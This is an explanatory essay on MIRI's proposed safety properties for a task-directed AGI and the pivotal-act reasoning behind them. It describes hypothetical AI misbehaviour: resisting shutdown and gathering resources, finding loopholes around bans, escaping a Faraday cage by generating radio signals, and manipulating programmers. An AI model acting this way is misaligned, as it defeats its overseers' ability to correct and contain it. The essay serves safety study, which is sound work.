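# Safety properties proposed for a task-directed AGI, and why one decisive task was thought to require them

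## What a task-directed AGI is and where the list of properties comes from

A task-directed AGI, or task AGI, is a proposed artificial general intelligence (a machine that can reason and act competently in most fields) that carries out a series of limited orders from people rather than pursuing large, open-ended goals on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI safe, developed the idea between about 2015 and 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, did most of the writing, and most of it is on Arbital, a wiki for explanatory articles.

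Six properties recur in this writing. The system should do its task while changing as little else as possible (low impact). It should interpret an instruction such as "make a burrito" narrowly, so that what it makes closely resembles the examples people gave it (conservative concepts). It should stop at an adequate solution instead of searching for the best one (mild optimization). It should not interfere when its operators correct it or shut it down (corrigibility). The operators should be able to understand its plans and its internal computation (transparency). Finally, it should know, model and affect only what the task needs (limited domain). MIRI's writers envisioned using such a machine for a "pivotal act", one action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects.

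### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-term. An AI that worked in an office without supervision would be a sovereign under this definition, even if it never took over anything.

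According to *Superintelligence 15*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he saw only a fine line between genies and sovereigns and thought each caste could more or less emulate the others. The castes therefore differ mainly in how people try to control them, since they could ultimately do nearly the same things. It isn't obvious which is safest. A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, since anyone who plans to confine a genie physically might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints. With an obedient AI, a great deal also depends on who gives the orders.

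Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adopts the concept of a genie and defines it as a system that carries out orders originated by people, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. A goal that could always be fulfilled slightly better with more effort does not qualify. This definition makes an oracle a subtype of task AGI, whereas Bostrom treated it as a separate category. Arbital distinguishes two further subtypes: an AI that modifies itself very weakly or not at all, so that its algorithms stay mostly known, and a "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world very well but barely models human minds.

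Arbital gives four reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign:

- It can ask its users questions before and during a task. This helps only if the system recognizes an ambiguous situation as ambiguous.
- Its designers can limit its powers to what the tasks need, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital calls this possible in principle, if someone solves the safety problems that come with it.
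- Its tasks end. They take up some region of space and time and some amount of effort, and then they are over. The advantage disappears if the system's preference for the finished state keeps rising as more effort goes in.
- A single task may be easier to describe than everything people value. Telling a machine to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is hard, but plausibly less hard than giving it a complete account of right and wrong.

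All four hopes depend on conditions, and much of the list of properties is an attempt to meet those conditions. According to Arbital, building a task AGI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the machine powerful enough for a pivotal act.

Arbital names moral hazard as the drawback of a task AGI, meaning the temptation to use it for ends that other people would call bad. This temptation lasts as long as people give the AGI orders, whereas with a sovereign it falls mainly in the development phase, when the developers perhaps hold no special power yet. Yudkowsky also warned that researchers who think about task AGIs from the start may dismiss problems too early. He advised them to list all the problems for a sovereign first, then check which ones a task AGI really makes easier.

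Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that literally taking orders makes an AGI much safer. In comments on the Arbital page, he proposed taking a genie that works safely and changing it so that it consults a human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have answered. He argued that this altered genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original would have failed as well. The most important predictions are easy. For example, the genie doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that users will not give orders that lead to their own deaths. The original genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical.

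Yudkowsky answered that predicting people completely and correctly is probably far harder than getting a cautious, low-impact genie to make a burrito, because the genie doesn't need to predict what anyone would think about the long-run effects of burrito-making. He put more than 50% probability on a sovereign being much harder to build. He also gave some probability to the opposite view, that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything specified at all, and that a sovereign adds perhaps one percent. The two did not settle their disagreement, which seems to depend mainly on whether "avoid side effects and check the big ones with me" is easier to specify than "do what I would approve of". Much of the case for the list depends on Yudkowsky's view that it is.

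### The broom and the cauldron

The third of Arbital's reasons, that tasks end, looks like the safest of the four. MIRI's standard example shows how it fails.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, explains why he described advanced machines in these terms. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle. An agent that avoids this and similar kinds of waste behaves as if it had a consistent utility function and consistent probabilities, whatever its code looks like. Since actions have uncertain results, such an agent compares them by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximizer takes the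 action with the highest total.

Now suppose that Mickey Mouse, as in the film *Fantasia*, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and programs it with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. For any action *a*, the expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = 1 \cdot P(\text{full} \mid a) + 0 \cdot P(\text{empty} \mid a) = P(\text{full} \mid a)$$

so maximizing utility comes to the same thing as maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim. If four buckets make the broom 99.9% certain and a further hundred buckets, or a second broom, would make it 99.99% certain, then the further buckets win, because 0.9999 is greater than 0.999. Nothing in the score counts against them. The broom floods the workshop in exact obedience to its program.

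MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk by then executive director Nate Soares, identifies two faults here. The first is that the score leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. Soares sketched a fuller version with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies, +0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". The second is that the program maximizes. The broom's goal was simple and bounded, with no extra points for extra water, but it became open-ended once the program maximized the probability of achieving it. Soares added that a system with a safe overall goal may contain a subprocess that maximizes something else, such as efficient use of memory. If the designers cannot track that subprocess, the safety of the overall goal may not help.

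### Three ways for a plan to go wrong

Three technical terms come up under almost every property on the list, and the broom illustrates each of them.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares a machine that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds and one that only keeps a single button pressed. All three do better with more matter and energy, which the third would use to build fortresses around its button. Staying switched on is useful in the same way, since a machine can't pursue its goal while it is suspended. None of this requires a built-in drive for power or survival. The claim is only about default behaviour, so designers can deliberately build exceptions, and corrigibility and limited domain are largely proposals for doing so. In 2016, Arbital treated instrumental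 convergence as a prediction about future systems because machine learning was then too weak to show it.

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be bizarre. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains this with an observation by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, that maximizing one quantity tends to push every unconstrained quantity to an extreme. In this case, fitting in as many smiles as possible requires making each one as small as possible. The search favors odd readings of the goal, so the problem is more than an ambiguous word. The article concludes that, unless another solution is found, the builders of a powerful agent need at least one of a system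 that knows and cares about everything people value, a system that optimizes only to a limited degree (mild optimization), or a system with low impact. A task AGI is supposed to make the first unnecessary, which leaves mild optimization and low impact. On this argument alone, a designer who had really achieved either could do without the other.

When someone forbids the first plan a search finds, the search next finds the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar plan that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. If the broom is told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the workshop anyway. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. When its programmers penalize giving people heroin, it moves on to cocaine. When they ban all the known drugs, it starts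 inventing a new one. They ban that too, and after several more rounds it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The last patch seems to hold until the AI, by then too capable for anyone to edit, finds that it can alter brains to produce their own opiates.

Patching works in a small enough world. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square leaves no loopholes, because a person can check every other square. In the real world, too many plans resemble a prohibited one for a person to check them all, so Arbital recommends listing the permitted kinds of strategy rather than continually adding to a list of prohibited ones. This is the main argument for conservatism.

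### Where the six properties come from

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an Arbital page from March 2016, is the closest thing to a specification of these six properties, though no single Arbital page lists them all. It describes a safe task AGI as one that people can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. The full instruction is "Just paint all cars pink", and the difficulty is in the word "just". The AGI should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, use white paint under a pink light because white is cheaper, or leave self-replicating nanomachines running after the last car is done.

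Yudkowsky then lists what this would take. The machine must have the right goal and must handle the "just". It must not run people over or use poisonous paint. It needs an abort button that also stops any nanomachines it has released. It should not improve itself or gather resources beyond what the painting needs, and it should ask before developing new technology. He calls this "only a preliminary list of some of the requirements and use-cases". He uses "requirements" loosely, covering non-poisonous paint as well as the abort button, and does not rank the items or work out what would follow if a machine met all but one.

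Arbital's main page on task AGI organizes the properties differently. It names low impact, mild optimization and conservatism as subtopics, alongside general problems such as getting the system to identify the intended goal. Transparency appears further down, as a single word in a list of "further problems". Limited AGI, the source of the limited-domain property, has its own subpage. The page tree of Arbital's *AI alignment* puts corrigibility outside the task AGI branch, as a concern for advanced AI in general.

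The boundaries between these topics were not yet settled. Arbital's *Corrigibility* has entries for conservative strategies, measures of low impact and "percentalization" (picking an action from the top 0.1% instead of the best one), but an editorial note on each assigns it to "Limited AI" instead. But in February 2017, Yudkowsky suggested in *Limited AGI* that limitation might itself be a subproblem of corrigibility. He also described mild optimization as a very general kind of limitation, and low impact as a hybrid of limitation and alignment, because a working impact penalty would remove a machine's incentive to carry out large plans. He therefore did not treat the six properties as independent safeguards.

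MIRI also published a version for machine learning researchers, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which sets out eight research topics. Three of them are mild optimization, conservative concepts and impact measures. In his 2017 talk, Soares summarized mild optimization as "don't try too hard", conservatism as "steer clear of absurd strategies", and impact measures as "don't have large unanticipated consequences". A fourth topic, averting instrumental incentives, covers a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources, and it includes corrigibility. The other four are noticing when training data leave a concept ambiguous, imitating humans reliably, helping an overseer judge what the system does, and giving the system goals about the state of the world instead of its own sensor readings.

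| Property | Arbital, on task AGI | Yudkowsky, pink cars | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Named subtopic | Open problem with its own heading | Own topic |
| Conservative concepts | Named subtopic | Open problem with its own heading | Own topic |
| Mild optimization | Named subtopic | Open problem with its own heading | Own topic |
| Corrigibility | Separate branch of the wiki | Abort button | Part of averting instrumental incentives |
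| Transparency | One of the "further problems" | Not listed | Nearest topic is informed oversight |
| Limited domain | Page beneath the main one | No needless self-improvement or resources | No topic of its own |

Low impact, conservatism and mild optimization recur across the texts, while the other three properties appear only in some, depending on each text's purpose. Even for the three recurring properties, the texts name problems but supply no designs. Soares told his audience that he could not build a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, however large a computer he was given.

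## Choosing the task: how a pivotal act turns preferences into requirements

How cautious or limited a task AGI must be depends on the job it will do. Filling a cauldron and painting every car on Earth call for very different machines. MIRI's writers had a far larger job in mind than either, and much of the urgency behind the list of properties comes from the size of that job. Yudkowsky hoped that a well-chosen pivotal task would also make the safety problem easier.

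### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so a hostile AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion because someone who asks for the easiest pivotal act wants ways to save the world, and wrecking it is probably much easier. A colleague of Yudkowsky's edited the page, with his agreement, to limit the term to good events that settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

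Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should resist stretching its definition, partly because of how research money gets spent. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because they know they can finish that paper. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Each of these claims might be true, but truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on economic growth, so the effect on the risk of extinction is probably tiny.

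Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. Dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, while a card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. The article sets no threshold between highly desirable and pivotal.

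One of its cases is a tightly boxed AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its makers chose in advance, within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (the standard axioms of mathematics). A program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as a superhuman intellect could be made, but nobody has found a theorem whose provability would save the world. If someone did, MIRI would make the boxed prover a research priority.

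Arbital does count uploading as pivotal. Suppose that a behaviorist genie, which barely models human minds, can build advanced nanotechnology. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so one week outside gives the researchers about 190 years to think. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload alone doesn't save anyone. It still counts as pivotal because there would be no uploads without the genie, and because people with centuries to check their work are in a completely different position from people racing the rest of the world.

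Arbital's list of events that are not pivotal includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Arbital's classification seems right so far, since the proof neither solved alignment nor stopped anyone from building more powerful AI.

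Two cases are borderline: a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120.

Arbital's central question about limited AI is whether an AI could carry out some pivotal act and still be much safer to build because it can't do certain other things. Google Maps is safe, but nobody can use it to carry out a pivotal act. Most of the interesting tasks seem to need general intelligence.

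### MIRI's backward chain

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute reported that its senior staff now expected AGI sooner than they had before. It also planned to publish explanations of its strategic views, including one on task-directed AGI and ways to limit the scope of such a system's work. A fundraising post that MIRI (2017) published in December gave a compressed version. It starts from a good long-run future, asks what would most likely have brought it about, and repeats the question until it reaches something people can do today:

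1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. At present people can say very little about this with confidence, and anyone who rushes to lock in one vision will probably get it catastrophically wrong.
2. To avoid that, people need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous systems.
3. The stable period can begin only after the acute risk period ends, the time during which some project could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI.
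4. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is for task-based AGI systems to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs.
6. For that, developers must build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities the job needs.
7. Success at this would depend on a project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety, good security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. Its developers would also need a detailed understanding of how their system solves problems.
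8. Leading researchers must therefore steer early toward kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take years to align afterwards.

MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions in the seventh step.

Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the steps in the list describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see in the world if things turned out well. Some readers had taken them for MIRI's own plan to build AGI, but MIRI's own work concerned the last step. The original post also allowed for other routes to a good outcome, which MIRI thought less likely but still worth some effort. So one step "requires" the next in the sense that MIRI could not think of a more plausible way to succeed, which is weaker than logical necessity.

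Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the least safety work they could get away with. Bensinger answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and then also keep its capabilities to the bare minimum. Each extra capability is one more thing to align and one more place for something to go wrong. For a rough sense of scale, suppose that developers have a 95% chance of making any one capability safe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all of *n* capabilities are safe is then

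$$0.95^{n}$$

which is about 60% for ten capabilities and 36% for twenty. These numbers are invented, and real failures would not be independent, but they show why MIRI wanted a short list.

Minimal capability doesn't make up for missing safety work. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a commenter asked whether developers could simply run a system at a smaller scale if it had one unsolved problem that they expected to appear only at a larger scale. The reply was that a project is probably "in a really bad state" if it has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI. A promising system would not even search for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved, and it would fail safely if it turned out much smarter than they intended.

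Another commenter could not tell whether a minimal aligned AGI was the same thing as a task AGI or an earlier machine that would help build one. In the chain, both names most naturally refer to one machine, with "task AGI" describing its job and "minimal aligned AGI" describing how little else it can do. The commenter also thought MIRI had never explained why it stopped aiming to build a sovereign directly. Bensinger wrote that MIRI had tried many times to put its thoughts on strategy into words it felt comfortable publishing, and had failed. Readers who want the argument from the task to the safety properties therefore have to assemble it themselves.

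### The argument from task to requirement

Assembled from MIRI's texts, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ending the acute risk period takes a machine above some minimum level of power.
2. A machine that powerful is not safe merely because of what it cannot do.
3. At that level of power, even a small flaw can kill everyone.
4. Nobody can correct a flaw that has killed everyone, so the developers may get only one try.
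5. Thus, whatever prevents fatal flaws has to work the first time the machine runs at full power.

Yudkowsky argued for a minimum level of power in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, in September 2021. He described a best case in which only a few projects have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people have code that would destroy the world if they turned up its intelligence. Someone has to use an AGI to prevent this within that time. Yudkowsky reasoned that if people could prevent it without an AGI, they could do so right now.

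His example, which he did not propose carrying out, was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. The nanomachines would have to operate in the complicated open world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it, because it was also far outside what is politically acceptable. He used the GPU example only to convey how much power the real act would take.

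The claim is easier to examine with two symbols. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the least capability that suffices for a pivotal act, and $c_{\text{safe}}$ the greatest capability at which a badly aligned machine is still too weak to do catastrophic harm. A "weak" pivotal act, one that a harmless machine could perform, exists only if

$$c_{\text{task}} \le c_{\text{safe}}$$

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky argued that there are no weak pivotal acts. Andrew Critch quotes the passage and agrees with it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), but rejects much of what Yudkowsky concludes from it.

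The evidence for this premise is weaker than its supporters' confidence suggests. It is mainly that nobody in a fairly small community has found a weak pivotal act, and a general argument that changing the world this much takes a lot of power. Yudkowsky withheld the act he really had in mind, so nobody else can check how much capability it needs. Someone writing a specification learns only that the machine should be able to do something about as hard as melting every GPU.

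If the premise is right, however, a designer can weaken a machine built for a pivotal task only down to $c_{\text{task}}$, whereas they could keep weakening one built for an ordinary task until it seemed safe. Any safety still missing at $c_{\text{task}}$ must come from how the machine works.

Yudkowsky thought that removing only the dangerous abilities would be much harder than it sounds. He gave the example of training a system to drive red cars well, which also makes it able to drive blue ones because the two problems have almost everything in common. A developer may be able to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but can't keep it from being able to. On this view, a task AGI will probably be able to gather extra resources and resist its operators, so safety requires that it not try to do either.

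Ngo was less sure that these abilities come together. He expected that AIs could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it, and he gave theorem-proving as an example. Yudkowsky did not rule out a machine that proved a theorem "only mildly far out of human reach" by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with deep search. He said that if such a proof would immediately save the world, he would consider building that machine a plausible route. Ngo cited GPT-3, an early language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some further evidence for his view, because AI got very far in mathematics without a catastrophe. But it isn't evidence that the same kind of system could perform a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky doubted.

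Ngo had also suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which AI makes progress on the alignment problem faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this was among the more dangerous options, because the machine would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would rather have it design nanosystems. A task that sounds harmless and academic may require more alignment than one that sounds alarming. Arbital's uploading case avoids this problem, since human researchers do the alignment work and the genie only has to build the scanner and the computers.

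The premise about small flaws rests partly on scale. A robot that uses poisonous paint on one car harms a few people, but a machine that uses it on every car on Earth harms people everywhere. The operators also can't rely on inspecting the plan first. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if they understood all its consequences, the machine would be weaker than they are in that field, and so no use for a task they can't do themselves. A safety property that works in nearly all cases may therefore be good enough for a robot painting one car but not for a pivotal act.

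This is so severe because there is no second try. Most engineering advances through failure, and so does the patching in Arbital's story of the AI that keeps finding new drugs to make people happy. That patching needs living programmers to notice each bad plan and forbid it. Yudkowsky believed people could align an AGI if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that really work. He feared they would have to get it right on the first dangerous attempt, before cheaper and less careful projects caught up. In 2022 he compared a system running a pivotal task to a nuclear core that stays safe only while its designers actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

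Even so, he said in the same year that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The requirements that follow from his argument are conditions for avoiding near-certain disaster, and they specify little about how well the machine should behave beyond that.

### The strawberry task and three grades of need

Yudkowsky's standard test case has the same structure as a pivotal act but a much smaller result. An AGI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. (Soares described a simpler task in a 2017 talk, putting a strawberry on a plate.) Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AGI has to be powerful. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops,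 they have shown either that it is corrigible or that it has a very good grasp of what people mean by "nothing else". People at MIRI considered this task similar in kind and difficulty to the pivotal acts they found most promising.

A machine can "need" a property in three ways. MIRI's texts do not sort the properties by these three ways, though Bensinger's remarks on minimal capability come close.

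Some properties are necessary to perform a task safely even without an AGI's unusual power. An ordinary kitchen robot, for example, has to know what a strawberry is and must not hit anyone with the plate.

Other safety properties are necessary because the AGI would be so powerful. A kitchen robot can't turn the surrounding city into a laboratory, so its designers don't have to make sure that it doesn't want to. An AGI that can copy living cells perhaps could. Like the broom filling the cauldron, it might also have a reason to keep going, since more instruments would make it slightly more certain that the two strawberries matched.

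Finally, the developers could add backup layers, such as a limit on the AGI's hardware. If the AGI truly has no interest in anything beyond the plate, the limit never comes into play. It matters only if the developers made a mistake elsewhere, so they have good reason to include it but shouldn't rely on it.

Only the second grade depends on the size of the task. A pivotal act makes restraint in using resources, which a weak machine can do without, necessary for survival, but it doesn't make safe paint any more necessary. A property's grade can also change with the rest of the design. For example, either mild optimization or low impact could prevent edge instantiation, so one might serve as a backup for the other. Bensinger's demand that the system fail safely if it turns out too smart suggests that MIRI would have wanted both.

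Some critics consider the strawberry task an unfair test. One objection is that an AI that cared about people would fail it, because about 1.8 people die every second and the AI would have to stand by while they died. Copying a strawberry and then stopping may also be a very unnatural goal for a machine that learns its values through training, because whatever led it to make the first strawberry would probably lead it to make another. If so, the strawberry task could be harder than the pivotal act it stands for, and failing it would prove little. Defenders answer that "nothing else" shouldn't be read too literally. The developers could put the AGI and its materials in a room, or even a football stadium, and require only that it not steer or directly affect the wider world. That makes the test more reasonable, but the developers must then decide which effects count, a problem that recurs in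 every attempt to measure impact.

### Objections to planning for a pivotal act

In 2022, Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that it would be better to drop the term. He thought it artificially divides actions into those that flip the gameboard and those that don't, and encourages people to look for heroic deeds. He called it a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one.

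He compared AI safety to safety at a nuclear power plant. Heroic firefighters may prevent a disaster one day, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of defense and small interventions throughout the system. He expected something similar with AI. For instance, developers may come to want aligned systems because they perform better. He did not claim that this force would be enough, but many such forces together could put the world on a safer path without any single event that people would recognize as decisive.

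Bensinger found the objection too general. He argued that because AGI is new, the rarity of decisive acts in the past is weak evidence about it. He also saw no smooth process that would lead from 2022 to a good future. Kulveit replied that this misstated his view. He had never denied that heroic acts can matter, only that most safety comes from them. Raemon agreed that people could reasonably avoid the pivotal-act frame, but maintained that a plan still has to get the world out of the acute risk period, and that many vague plans don't, even when combined.

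Yudkowsky and Kulveit both compared AI to nuclear power but drew very different lessons. Their disagreement seems to depend on whether people survive the early failures. Nuclear engineers built up their layers of defense over decades, partly by studying accidents. AI developers will get the same chance only if the first serious accident doesn't kill everyone. If they do get it, no single safety property has to be perfect, and many items on the list become layers that support each other.

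Critch objected to one laboratory acting alone. He agreed that humanity probably needs to change course, but wanted many institutions to bring this about in a "pivotal process". He imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can disable any equipment running rogue AI agents. Several states and companies could each build a part. A laboratory that planned to do all this alone would frighten its rivals into racing it. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might reasonably worry about employing them.

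Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused. He also asked whether "more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the software. This last question matters most for the requirements, because if the process needs such AGIs, spreading the work across institutions doesn't lower the minimum level of power, and each of those AGIs needs the same properties. If ordinary engineering and diplomacy are enough, the first premise of the argument from the task is false.

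Another objection is political. A group that uses an AGI to stop everyone else from building one becomes a kind of world government and is tempted to use its power for other things. Defenders of the plan admit this danger, but answer that a group which rushes to build a sovereign takes just as much control of the future and leaves itself less time to decide what to do with it.

In the discussion under Raemon's post, one commenter pointed out that a six-year delay is pivotal only if someone has a second plan that works within six years. The commenter preferred acts that let people wait as long as they need. Even shutting down every rival project might not achieve this, because the winning group could face internal pressure to launch a sovereign quickly. It would then have to choose the sovereign's goals in a hurry and might overlook a serious flaw. A task AGI could therefore perform its task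 perfectly and still leave humanity in danger, though this doesn't weaken the case for a safe one.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI moved away from the plan. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the research push the institute began in 2017 had "largely failed". Chief executive Malo Bourgon explained in a strategy update that in 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

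Such an agreement had always looked so hard to enforce that MIRI had put more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI. MIRI changed its mind because it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the other plans he knew of. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

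The new strategy kept part of the 2017 chain: MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period, but through governments instead of a task AGI. According to the same update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading, and have the resulting smarter people work on alignment. Arbital had listed both intelligence enhancement and uploading as potential pivotal acts years earlier.

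If a halt holds, nobody has to build a machine powerful enough for a pivotal act, and developers can again keep their systems safe by keeping them weak. The properties that were necessary only because of that power stop being urgent, though any safe machine still needs the rest. But the premises about fatal flaws and second tries concern what a machine can do, whatever its owners want it for. They also apply to a company that builds an equally powerful AGI to sell software, and that company has less reason than MIRI's imagined project to keep the machine's abilities to a minimum.

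## Limiting what the system knows and can do

A pivotal act requires a powerful system, but probably not one that is powerful at everything. A system that designs molecular machinery might not need to understand politics, its own source code or the people who run it. The Limited AGI proposal, which Yudkowsky sketched on Arbital, is based on this hope.

### "Don't run the search"

Developers who don't want their AGI to use the Internet could unplug the network cable and put the processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. But if the AGI is searching for a way online, these barriers work only if the search fails, and a superhuman search may consider routes that nobody has imagined. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* mentions one that people have already thought of, in which a computer produces mobile-phone signals by accessing its memory in a clever pattern.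 The principle is that developers should never run a computation that looks for ways to hurt them, however well they have contained it. For a limited AGI, Yudkowsky shortened this to "don't run the search".

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* uses the same example to explain the difference. A directed AI that gets Internet access uses it well, because it pursues good results and can identify the actions that produce them. A limited AI that gets Internet access does nothing with it, because its programmers never approved the Internet as something to think about. Opposing the AI means unplugging the cable and building the cage. Developers should still build the cage, just as nuclear plants have containment shells, but their plan shouldn't depend on it. Limits matter more, because they are the developers' main protection wherever the system isn't yet fully aligned.

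MIRI's writers also had a principle of minimality, under which the builders of the first AGI should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine. This may not be the plan with the least alarming physical actions, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky would rather have an AGI design nanosystems than do alignment research. The principle also applies to searches inside the machine. Checking which of several molecules is stiff enough is fairly safe, but searching every field for a faster way to build a molecular gripper is dangerous, because the search might arrive at flattering the laboratory manager. Most searches should therefore stay within one domain. Searches across all domains should be rare and visible, and the operators should approve each one and check its result.

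The designers also have to choose between banning topics and approving them. A list of banned topics (a blacklist) has the same weakness as the list of banned drugs in Arbital's story of the happiness machine, because the AI can turn to a substitute that isn't on the list. An AI that may not study psychology could study advertising, or the sounds that make a particular guard open a particular door. A list of approved topics (a whitelist) forbids everything new by default, but it requires constant supervision because somebody has to decide about each new topic.

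### The behaviorist genie

The best-developed limit concerns minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that doesn't model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside people's heads. Arbital names four dangers that the limit might reduce:

- Mindcrime. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so the machine could create and harm such beings merely by working out how people would react to something.
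- Deceiving or manipulating the programmers, which is much easier for a system that can predict what they will believe.
- Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. An AI that can't model minds, including its own, would find this somewhat harder.
- Hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which the AI might start to imagine in dangerous detail.

Another argument for keeping the system from thinking about people is that it would make oversight easier. Developers who can partly see inside a system may learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. It is much harder to tell whether a system is modeling its operators to help them or to manipulate them, because both models contain much the same information. If the system is not supposed to think about people at all, any such thought is a warning sign. But human oversight makes this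 limit harder to keep, because a system that learns from people's comments on its reasoning also learns about the people who make them.

A limit on modelling people would be hard to build. The machine would need a reliable way to detect when it was modelling a person, even if its task was to model something that people influence, such as traffic. To avoid mindcrime it might need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies a computation as not being a person. The test would need to have no loopholes and still pass enough harmless computations for the machine to do its work. A system that can't model people closely also can't learn much from them about what they want, even for a single order.

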